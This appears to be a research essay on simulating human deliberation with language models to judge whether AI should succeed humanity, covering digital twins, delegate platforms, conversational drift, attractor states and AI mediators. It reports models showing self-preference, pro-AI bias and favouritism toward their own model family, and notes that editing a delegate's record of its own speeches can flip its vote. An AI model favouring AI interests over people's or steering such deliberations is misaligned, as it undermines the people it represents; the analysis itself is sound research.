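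Models also differ in how they treat other AI systems. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave five models tasks that included building experiments that might distress another model. When the experiment gave its subject an impossible task, Claude Opus 4.8 added a way for the subject to leave in 29% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 18% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2%. Claude and Gemini also treated models from their own family better than others, while Grok treated its own family worse. Claude showed the most concern overall, though the researchers all work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. Humans give up very little when a model protects another AI from distress, so these results don't show how the models would choose if human and AI interests conflicted.

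Researchers can easily mistake a model's favorable answers about AI technology for a preference for AI over people. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that an AI-related title alone raised the salary that models predicted for a job by about 10%. A model that predicts high salaries for AI jobs could still favor human control of the future in its answers.

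### Which way the bias on succession points

No published study seems to have asked a range of models whether AI should succeed humanity. The nearest measurement is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 models how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Those forecasts don't show whether the models favour succession, since a model could rate it as likely without rating it as good, or the reverse. Everything else about models' bias on this question is inferred from related topics.

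Training may bias a model for or against human succession. Developers have commercial and safety reasons to train models to defer to people, and such models may reject any proposal to replace humanity. But the training data also includes a long tradition of impartial moral argument, in which species matters no more than race. A model that has learned these arguments may defend them more readily than an attachment to humanity that most people never feel the need to justify.

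The best hint about which influence would be stronger comes from questions about animals. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), most models scored lower than people on a questionnaire that measures prejudice in favour of humans. But when asked whom to save from a sinking boat, the models nearly always chose one human over several animals, and did so more consistently than people did. A model might similarly support humanity's successors when discussing principles in a philosophy seminar but oppose them when choosing in a vote, so the verdict could depend on which of the two the designers used.

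### Can better training data fix this?

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be neutral. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested this in six versions of one experiment on models' favouritism toward themselves. The bias stayed the same in five and fell slightly in the sixth.

Developers could rebalance the corpus instead. This may not require retraining from scratch, since Tice and colleagues got most of their improvement by adding documents only in the final tenth of pretraining. But weighting everyone alive equally would require more than a sixth of the text to come from India, where hundreds of millions of people have never published anything. Developers could fill the gap with interviews, which would be slow, or with synthetic text from models that already have the biases in question.

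Using several models helps if their biases differ. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, probably because their pretraining data overlap. Agreement among them may therefore only reflect correlated errors. Comparing models is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement. If two assistants built from the same pretrained weights gave opposite verdicts on succession, the designers would know to look for the cause in later training.

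They could also train a model for the purpose. Each version that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip, or roughly $50,000 at $2.50 an hour, but a model that small is poor at philosophy, and a far more capable one would cost vastly more. Mazeika and colleagues suggest adjusting a finished model until its preferences match those of a citizens' assembly, and report that this reduced political bias. But a language model simulated their assembly, using citizen profiles from the US census, so it represented only that model's version of one country. Even with real citizens from every country, this would be a bad way to prepare a model for a debate on succession, because the model would start with the answer people gave before reflecting.

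No corpus could be neutral on this question. If developers removed everything about AI, the deliberators would know too little to discuss it, and the remaining text would still include stories of parents making way for their children and of settlers driving out the existing inhabitants. Giving both sides equal space would present a view that few people hold as if half of humanity held it. Matching the views of living people would favour current opinion, and selecting the best arguments would require someone to judge them first. Even careful balance can have large side effects. In *Story Imprinting*, stories that assigned the universities at random still raised the probability of choosing the future-focused charity from 16% to 69%.

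The designers could instead bias the training data on purpose, giving one model extra text in favour of succession and another extra text against it, then put both through the same deliberation. If both models reached the same verdict, the extra text probably didn't decide it, though a bias in the rest of their shared training data still might have. If the verdicts differed, the designers would learn that the choice of training text could decide whether humanity is succeeded, and they would have no neutral model to break the tie.

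## Simulating particular people

Each deliberator in a simulated reflection should start with a particular person's views and revise them when that person would. Researchers have measured how well models reproduce people's initial views, and have begun to test how well they reproduce the changes.

### Building a stand-in

The simplest method is a demographic prompt, which gives the model only facts such as age, job and region, as with the 60-year-old farmer in northern Nigeria. The prompt leaves out what distinguishes one such farmer from another, so the model fills in those details, reflecting any cultural skew in its training data.

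Designers can put a long interview with the farmer, or the farmer's answers to hundreds of survey questions, into the model's context window. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines a digital twin as a model built from one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. An agent can also have a stored memory, a file of notes about the person that it updates after each conversation and reads before speaking for them.

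Unlike these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, making the model more likely to produce what real people wrote in a given situation. Few people have written enough to train a model on their writing alone, so one model is usually trained on many people's writing and given the individual's details in its prompt. A delegate is a stand-in that deliberates on behalf of an absent person.

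### What makes a stand-in good enough

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a person's stand-in shouldn't be tested on whether it is exactly as likely as the person to say any given thing in any situation. That test is too strict because a stand-in needn't reproduce someone's spelling mistakes if they don't affect the decision. It is also too lax because small errors in single replies can build up over a discussion and lead the group to a different decision.

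They instead compare outcomes, and count stand-ins as good if the group reaches a result worth as much to its members, on average, as the one it would have reached with the people themselves. Let ω be the outcome with real people, ω′ the outcome with stand-ins, and Q a way of scoring outcomes. If the gap is measured as an absolute difference, the error is the largest value of |E[Q(ω)] − E[Q(ω′)]| across all decision rules and scores under consideration, where E is the average over many runs.

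For example, suppose real people would support succession 70 to 30 and their stand-ins support it 60 to 40. Both groups would approve succession by a simple majority, so the stand-ins would pass a test that used that rule. But only the real people would approve it under a two-thirds rule. Designers would therefore have to test the stand-ins under every voting rule they might use.

Jarrett and colleagues tried simulating particular people with data from 2,290 people in Britain who had discussed political questions in small groups. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a shared statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. They fine-tuned models to write the criticisms and tested them on 462 people whose words were not in the training data. When the fine-tuned models replaced one person's criticism, or everyone's, approval of the final statement, as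 predicted by another model, fell little or not at all. But people still wrote all the opinions, and the test did not measure people's actual approval of the resulting statements.

Replacing one person also made little difference because the mediator tended to ignore unusual criticisms. This shows a weakness in the definition, which counts a delegate as good even if it never mentions a minority's objection, as long as the procedure would have ignored that objection anyway.

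### Matching people's present answers

Early results on individuals were encouraging. In 2024, researchers built agents from two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. People don't always repeat their answers, so the researchers divided each agent's accuracy by the person's consistency when they answered again two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* gives scores of 0.83 for agents with only the interview, 0.86 with survey answers added, and 0.74 with only demographic facts. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, an agent that scores 0.83 matches about 66% of that person's answers. The score for economic games was 0.66.

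Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) later ran a stricter test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They point out that the interview study's data aren't public, and that models may already have seen the well-known surveys used to check such agents. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to join 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part in all. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between twin and person, as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that do too.

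| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers helped the model rank people but hardly improved its predictions of what each person thought. For example, if two similar people answer 2 and 4, their demographic twins might both answer 3, while their full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins are in the right order, but all four predictions are off by one point. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but the results didn't improve much.

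The twins varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins were most accurate for people who were richer, better educated and politically moderate, and who attended religious services moderately often. They also accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people did, and rated ideas as less creative when told that a human had produced them. Either tendency could matter in a debate about AI successors, though the twins also trusted people more than the humans did.

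A digital twin can leave the questions it is least sure about to the person it simulates. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), twins answered only when the model assigned its answer a probability above 75%, which it did for 51.1% of questions. The answers they gave were still off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, enough to turn mild opposition to succession into neutrality.

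### Predicting how people change their minds

Two people may both oppose succession today, one because she thinks machines can't feel anything and the other because he believes God gave humans charge of the world. Good evidence that machines can feel might change her mind but not his. A model could match both people's current answers and still wrongly predict that the evidence would persuade them both. A simulated reflection depends mainly on predicting how people would respond to such evidence.

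In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three online comments on each topic. The researchers then had six models predict each person's final view from the person's starting view, demographics and personality, and the same comments.

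Five of the six models showed no overall bias toward one side, but all six were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. People often didn't change their answer, so a model that always predicted no change might also have done quite well. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and the models' rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to people's own rankings. All six models failed when they also had to guess people's starting views. Demographic and personality details did not consistently help.

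Models also have trouble recognising which arguments persuade people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from an online forum where people ask others to change their views. In each pair, the person who had asked credited one reply, but not the other, with changing their mind. Models playing that person misjudged 41% to 46% of replies, while random guessing would misjudge half. Some of these may not be real errors, since the person may never have read the uncredited reply. But the models agreed with one another much more than with people. They gave too little weight to emotional appeals and preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more often persuaded by something new.

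Tests of whole discussions have had similar results. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded the private opinions of 2,788 Americans before and after they talked in groups of four. Digital twins of these people converged more than the people had. Fine-tuning reduced the difference, but the twins still changed their opinions differently from the people.

The closest test to a public reflection is based on a panel of citizens that South Korea asked in 2017 whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built 498 agents from the records of people who answered the first survey, using their age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before reading anything, 57% of the real panellists with a view wanted to resume construction. The figure was 59.3% after they had studied the arguments and 59.2%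 after a three-day meeting. Among the agents, support for resuming construction started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model, and ended between 31% and 49% after their debates. With all six models, the agents therefore reached the opposite verdict to the real panel. Their debates were much more limited than the real meeting, and five facts are little to go on when simulating a person, so agents with more detailed profiles and fuller debates might do better.

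Jang and colleagues also gave each agent an argument against its position and varied who had supposedly made it. When they presented the argument as something the agent itself had said earlier, 81% to 93% of agents changed sides. Anyone who could edit a delegate's record of its own earlier speeches might therefore be able to change its vote.

These tests all cover minutes or days, and none seems to check predictions of how someone's moral views would change over years. Small errors could add up over a longer reflection. Suppose a model has a 1% chance in each round of wrongly switching a simulated person's answer to a yes-or-no question. Some errors cancel out, but after 100 rounds the chance that the answer matches the real person's is ½(1 + 0.98^100), or about 57%. The errors would matter less if good arguments eventually brought everyone to the same conclusion, but then the designers would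 have little reason to simulate particular people.

### Delegates on Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Each agent interviews its user and keeps a memory of what it learns. At intervals the user chooses, it looks for open deliberations, joins those it judges it knows enough about, and writes an opinion for the user. It can also propose a shared statement, and it ranks everyone's proposals. A voting method that compares the statements in pairs then picks a winner. Users can instead send their agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent interviews them on the topic before it joins.

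Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were by turning each text into a list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity between lists, which is 1 for identical lists.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| By an agent running outside the platform | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

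In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Almost all of those agents had what Low and colleagues call a substantial profile, which required only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Longer profiles didn't make opinions more distinctive, and if anything went with slightly more similar ones (rank correlation 0.15).

The most likely explanation is that the model uses its own view of the topic where the memory lacks information. The evidence for interviews is weaker than the gap suggests, because it rests on 33 opinions and users who complete an interview may already have more distinctive views. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users really agree. The researchers didn't ask users to rate how well each opinion represented them.

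They also compared the platform's way of choosing a statement with nine others, on ten deliberations. Two language models judged whether each agent's user would prefer the chosen statement to one that a model had written in one step from all the opinions. The platform's method won 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other, the highest share from both. However, its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but the judges disagreed about how well its statements represented the users, preferring them in 26% and 87% of comparisons. Because the judges disagreed so much, the users themselves would have to say which statement represented them best.

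Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions and rankings at any time, and a weekly email shows them an action by the agent that may have misrepresented them. Yet of the 91 users whose agents on the platform had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. A correction usually updates the agent's memory but doesn't change opinions the agent has already given in similar deliberations.

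The platform also can't distinguish between a user correcting the agent's mistake and a user who has changed their mind. The designers of a long reflection would need to know which had happened, because a mistake is a reason to distrust the agent, while a change of mind may be what the reflection was meant to produce.

### Why flattened differences matter for succession

A model can correctly predict whether each person favours or opposes succession and still get the overall verdict wrong. Suppose 20 people out of 100 think replacing humanity would be sacrilege and rate succession at −5, while the other 80 mildly favour it at +1. The average is −0.2, so succession narrowly fails. Now suppose the model's default is +1 and it moves every simulated person's rating halfway toward that. The 20 objectors now rate succession at −2 and the average rises to +0.4, so succession wins even though nobody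 has changed sides.

Moving everyone halfway toward the group's average would leave the verdict at −0.2 but weaken the objectors' opposition to −2.6. This would matter under a rule like Yudkowsky's, in which a few people's firm opposition can outweigh many people's weak support.

The studies suggest that real simulations make such errors. Most of the models that Pohl and colleagues tested predicted too few strong opinions. In a survey experiment, Jang and colleagues gave a model 640 detailed Korean personas. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of policy options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. The personas were also no better than chance at showing which of two groups supported a policy more.

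Religious objections are especially easy to lose in simulation. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built were less accurate for people who attended religious services very often or very rarely, and some of the firmest opposition to succession may come from the most devout. A model might restate a believer's duty to God as a general concern about human dignity. Another deliberator could then answer that concern by promising to treat humans well, which would leave the original objection unanswered.

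Designers could interview people about succession itself, record how strongly they feel and why, and measure the models' errors separately for each religious and cultural group. They could also recruit extra people from the groups that models represent worst and pay them to check their delegates, since few Habermolt users checked theirs unprompted. These steps would improve the starting views, but they would not show whether a believer would give up her objection after a century of argument. A model that predicted she would might only be shifting its simulation of her toward its own default view.

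## Running a long deliberation among language models

Delegates that start with the right views can still lose them during the debate. Drift is a change in a participant's position or role without a good reason. A delegate for someone who thinks succession is sacrilege might be comparing welfare totals two hundred speeches later, even though nobody answered that person's objection. Homogenization is the loss of differences between participants, so that a hundred delegates end up expressing the same worries in the same words. In an attractor state, the whole conversation settles into a pattern of content or style, largely regardless of the topic.

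### Why long conversations change course

The usual explanation is feedback. Each reply continues the conversation so far, so a small tendency in one message helps shape the next. Suppose the tone of each reply is 90% that of the previous message and 10% the model's own default. After 20 replies, only 12% of the opening tone is left, and the conversation sounds mostly like the model's default, however it began. If replies also exaggerate, the tone can go well beyond the default. A tone that gets 5% warmer with each reply is more than four times as warm after 30 replies.

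Training also makes models tend to agree, because human raters often prefer answers that agree with them. A model that has learned this from people may also defer to other models. In self-play, every participant is a copy of the same model with the same defaults, so none is likely to correct the others. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, cite a proof by Estornell and Liu that debating models of similar ability converge on the majority opinion. They also cite experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues in which debaters moved toward their model's own social biases whichever side they were assigned.

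The third suspect is the summaries, which can drop detail each time a model rewrites them.

### Debates on twenty topics

Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics, including the death penalty, zoos and space colonization, for 20 turns each. They told one debater that it believed in the proposal and the other that it was opposed, and gave each some reasons. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, such as Grok 4.1 or Claude Haiku 4.5 (self-play), and others were two different models.

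Ko and Geiping turned every message into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, subtracted the average for its topic, and compared where the debates ended. Self-play debates began close together, but each model's debates then moved to a region typical of that model. This also happened when both copies had the neutral role of "discussant", and when the researchers repeated some debates with three random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

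Ko and Geiping's basin separation score is meant to show how distinct these regions are. For each model, the score is the average squared distance between its final messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by the average squared distance from its final messages to their own centre. They take a score above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and every model scored above 1, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash.

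But this score cannot be below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points is W_A + W_B + D², where W_A and W_B are each set's average squared distance from its own centre and D is the distance between the centres. The score therefore equals 1 + (W_B + D²)/W_A. Two models whose messages were spread identically around the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models scored below 2.

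Other measures in the study could have come out either way, and they give weaker support. For only three of the eight models was the spread between the models' centres larger than the spread of the model's own endings. Grouped by model, the endings had a silhouette score of 0.066, on a scale from −1 to 1 where a high score means that points lie closer to their own group than to others. For five models, debates on different topics were further apart at the end than at the start. The regions seem real, but they are broad and overlap.

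The changes in how the models argued are clearer. A language model rated every message. Between the first three turns and the last three, average agreement with the previous speaker rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and reliance on logic and evidence, as opposed to feeling, fell from 0.41 to −0.19, both on a scale from −1 to 1. The share of rebuttal fell from 16% to 6%. The growing agreement could mean that the debaters were persuading each other, but it would be odd for them to rely less on logic and evidence as they did so.

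In mixed pairs, the two models usually ended closer together than they had in self-play (24% closer on average), but some models influenced their partners much more than others. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way from its usual ending toward its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved only 27%. Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

These distances reflect style as well as opinion, so Ko and Geiping also asked the debaters after each turn how far they agreed with statements about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen debaters on both sides tended to move toward neutral. Some GPT debaters that started as opponents came to support the proposal, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. If models behaved this way in a debate on succession, the result could depend on which side's model shifted its position less.

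### Spiritual bliss and what came after it

The best-known attractor state appeared in open-ended conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. In the model's system card (May 2025), which describes pre-release tests, Anthropic reports that 90–100% of these conversations quickly turned to consciousness or the copies' own existence. They then moved to profuse thanks and spiritual or poetic language. By 30 turns, most had reached themes such as cosmic unity, sometimes expressed in emoji or blank messages. Ko and Geiping apply the 90% figure to the whole progression, but Anthropic reports it only for the opening talk of consciousness.

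In 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of the model, the word "consciousness" came up an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish, Jake Eaton described it as "some sort of feedback loop". According to Ko and Geiping, the writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth.

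Giving the model a task didn't always prevent this. In automated tests where Opus 4 had a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. If each further 50 turns carried the same risk, three-quarters of interactions would reach it within 500 turns. A simulated century of debate could have 1.8 million speeches. When Anthropic let the copies end their conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, before it turned spiritual. Letting deliberators decide when to stop might therefore avoid the attractor, but only because the debate would be too short to reach it.

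Later Claude models settle into other patterns. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic for each of several models, based on 200 conversations of 30 turns per model.

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | about 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | about 35% |
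| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | about 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange is a performance | about 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | about 50% |

The lower figure for Opus 4 probably reflects a different way of counting, since a conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it. Haiku's result is consistent with the pattern Ko and Geiping found in its debates. *Section 7*, another page of the summary, reports that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations with itself ended in circular talk about being unable to conclude.

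The card for Mythos Preview also describes what happens when a user repeatedly sends only "hi". Anthropic found that after about seven confused turns, the model starts telling stories or fun facts. These get more elaborate for 50 to 100 turns, and the model often ends up replying with just "hi" or an emoji or two. The user adds nothing new, so the model must be reacting mostly to its own earlier messages.

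Habits like these could affect a verdict on succession regardless of the arguments. Copies of Opus 4 whose conversation had turned to celebrating machine consciousness might overrate the chance that AI successors would feel anything. Copies of Mythos Preview might never reach a conclusion, which under most defaults would leave humans in charge. A structured debate with speakers, votes and a fixed question should be less vulnerable than an idle conversation, but nobody has tested one lasting anywhere near a simulated century.

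### Groups become more utilitarian

Discussion can also push moral views in a consistent direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models judge moral dilemmas alone, and then in groups of two or three copies that talked for up to six rounds. Each copy rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good.

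Groups gave higher ratings. Overall, discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.4 (a shift of 0.31 in log-odds). For personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, it multiplied the odds by 1.8 (a shift of 0.594). Ratings did not change significantly for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that kills one to save many. In separate estimates for each model, the log-odds shift ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

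Suppose each deliberator has a 40% chance of supporting succession before any discussion. A shift of 0.594 would raise this to 55%, enough for a simple majority, and Gemma's shift would raise it to 78%, enough for a two-thirds majority.

Whether discussion would move a succession debate this way depends on the question. Forcing living people to give way to successors looks like a personal dilemma, in which groups accept more harm. A gradual, voluntary succession that harms no one is less like pushing someone off a bridge, so discussing it might produce no shift. Greater concern for total welfare doesn't always favour succession, since critical-level deliberators with a high threshold would still vote against it.

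The reason for the shift also matters, because groups that become more impartial may give less weight to attachment to humanity, while groups that only become more willing to cause harm may accept a succession that people resist. Keshmirian and colleagues write that impartial concern rose in groups, but their estimates for impartial concern are negative in five of the six models, and those for willingness to harm are positive in five of the six. These results are hard to reconcile, so the cause of the shift is still unclear.

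Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas, so a faithful simulation should show some shift. According to the study that Keshmirian and colleagues rely on, people shift because they pay more attention to consequences. The reasons varied among the models, and some became more likely to break rules in general. A simulated group could therefore match the size of the human shift on familiar dilemmas and still respond differently to a new one.

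### Losing a role over thousands of steps

The longest measurements come from coding sessions. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the context of a real 9,643-step programming session at 12 points. They gave each copy to a model and asked unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat might choose Python after part of the session. Another model rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3, and Ding and colleagues compared these ratings with ratings of answers given after meaningless filler of the same length.

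The real session lowered the rating by at least 0.30 points for 17 of 23 models, and by 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In a wider test on 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Compaction, in which software replaces old context with a summary, changed the result by an average of only −0.03 across 169 cases. The size of the drift is uncertain because the five models judging the wider test disagreed even about its average direction. Newer models also vary a lot. The rating dropped by 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and hardly at all for GPT-6.

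A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual assistant manner in nearly every model. But part of it described the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, which is wrong for a delegate meant to speak for a farmer in northern Nigeria. Designers would have to remind the delegate who the farmer is and what he believes, and these coding tests don't show whether that would work.

This kind of drift affects more than tone. In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) studied 200 conversations among ten agents, totalling 14,832 turns. They measured how closely a model's internal state matched its task, its role and the latest shared information. In turns that another model labelled as drifted, all three similarities fell from about 0.80 to 0.43, so a delegate that has drifted from its role has probably also drifted from the question.

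Stricter role instructions and retrieving old messages recovered at most 0.03 of this loss, while adjusting the model's internal state as it wrote recovered 0.31. That adjustment requires access to the model's internals, so anyone running a debate on a closed model would need its developer to make it, and the developer might have an interest in the verdict.

### What 1,800 summaries leave out

A deliberation of 1.8 billion tokens would fill a one-million-token context window 1,800 times. If software summarises the debate each time the window fills, and each summary replaces the last, an early argument must be kept in about 1,800 summaries to reach the end. If its chance of being kept each time is p, its chance of reaching the end is p^1800. If the running summary takes up half the window, the software must summarise twice as often.

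| Chance of surviving each summary | After 1,800 summaries | After 3,600 summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | about 1 in 72 million | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 17%, or about one in six | 3% |
| 99.99% | 84% | 70% |

The calculation assumes that nobody thinks of the argument again. If an argument has a 1% chance of disappearing in each round and, once lost, a 0.5% chance of returning, it will be present about a third of the time in the long run (0.005/0.015). Repeated summaries would tend to leave the arguments that the model produces easily, because those will keep coming back. A religious objection that entered the debate only because someone interviewed a particular believer may never return.

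An argument may also change over repeated summaries before it disappears. A believer's duty to God could become a cultural preference after several rewritings, even if each looks like a fair summary of the one before. Ko and Geiping cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models that repeatedly paraphrased a text ended up alternating between two versions.

The designers could avoid much of this loss by keeping the full transcript and summarising each million tokens directly from it, at 10,000 tokens per summary. A context window could then hold about 100 summaries. A second round would reduce the 1,800 summaries to 18, and a third would combine these into one. An argument would pass through three summaries instead of 1,800, and even with a 90% chance of surviving each, it would reach the end 73% of the time.

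### Which remedies would help

Mixing models keeps a debate from being among copies of one model, but Ko and Geiping's results show that a mixed debate can still settle near the habits of its most influential model. The designers could measure each model's influence beforehand and use every model equally often on both sides. They should also include models that resist agreement, since two agreeable models may just converge in a new way. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68% closer together when they debated each other than when each debated itself.

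A fixed record of dissent preserves arguments that summaries would drop. Each minority could write its own case, and software could copy it word for word into every later context. A hundred statements of 500 words would take up about 7% of a million-token window. But participants can ignore a statement, and it won't cover objections raised after it was written. A fresh copy of each delegate, built from the person's original interview, could update the statement. Keshmirian and colleagues also suggest adding dissenting voices to groups, though an agent told to disagree may argue badly for a view that nobody in the debate holds.

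Restarting from a clean context removes whatever has built up in the conversation, but the restarts would have to be frequent, because Ding and colleagues found that drift begins early. Ko and Geiping's repeated runs also ended in similar regions, so ten restarts of one model might all reach the same verdict because they share an attractor. Restarts are more useful if each begins with a different model, order of speakers or opening argument.

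People could also stop the debate at fixed points to read samples and check whether the delegates are still playing their roles. One person spending an hour on each of the 1,800 summaries would need about a year. The reviewers would need a rule for when to intervene. If they restarted the debate whenever its direction surprised them, they would slowly steer it toward their own view of succession.

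### Telling drift from honest persuasion

A change of mind is honest persuasion only if it depends on the argument's content. The designers can test this by copying the debate just before a delegate changes its mind and continuing it from there many times, with and without the argument. Suppose 60 of 100 copies drop their opposition to succession after hearing evidence that AI systems can suffer. If 55 of 100 also drop it when an irrelevant text of the same length replaces the evidence, the change was mostly drift unrelated to the evidence. If only 5 do, the evidence probably persuaded them.

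In the control that Ding and colleagues used, sessions in shuffled order, and even unrelated sessions, changed the models' manner about as much as the real session did, so no particular exchange in the real session could have caused the change. Running 200 copies at each of the 1,800 summaries would cost less than $100,000 at the cached price for Claude Opus 5.5, if each copy read a full context window and wrote a short reply.

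A second test is to reverse the argument. If a delegate moves toward succession after good evidence that AI systems can suffer, it should move away from succession after equally good evidence that they can't. If it moves toward succession in both cases, the shift comes from a tendency of the model or the group. The designers could also restate the argument in another style and hide who made it, to see whether the delegate still changes its position.

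The tests can mistake real persuasion for drift. If ten speakers have already made the same point, removing the eleventh speech will change nothing. To avoid this, the designers would have to remove every earlier version of the argument, including those in the summaries. A clever fallacy would also pass the tests, because delegates would change their minds only if they heard it, so someone would still have to judge whether the argument was good.

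## Using AI to mediate and combine judgments

After a long debate, the designers must combine many separate opinions into one verdict. They can hold a vote, but someone must first write the options. A mediator is an AI system that drafts statements meant to express common ground among people who participate directly. The drafts can influence what people agree to, even if every vote counts equally.

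### How the Habermas Machine works

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a mediator called the Habermas Machine. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. It works as follows:

1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
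2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on what that member wrote.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule under which a draft wins if it would beat every other draft head to head. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote.
5. The machine repeats this simulated election to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
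6. Each member privately criticizes the chosen statement, and the machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way.
7. The members rank the revised statements, then say whether they prefer the best of them to the original.

Each question takes about 15 minutes, and the members never talk to one another directly. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings.

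### What the 2024 study found

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the machine in experiments with 5,734 adults in the UK. In 75 groups of six, one member acted as mediator, after receiving some training, and earned a bonus for each statement that beat the machine's. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at expressing the majority view, but no better at including the minority's. The human mediators weren't professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism.

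People's own opinions also moved. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed. After three rounds with the machine, this gap had grown by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to about four people in a hundred moving from the minority side to the majority side. In one set of groups, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When people only read and rated one another's opinions, the gap didn't change.

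The machine's statements reflected minority opinions. The people who held them made up 29% of a group on average, and in an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People still moved toward the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers then recruited 200 people representative of the UK population for a virtual citizens' assembly on nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of them.

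| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero | 75% | 80% |

The evidence that opinions changed is strongest for prisons and asylum, while opinions on Brexit didn't change at all. If these had been votes, an hour of mediated discussion would have given easier asylum a narrow majority and raised support for prison reduction above two-thirds. Changes this large could easily decide a vote on succession.

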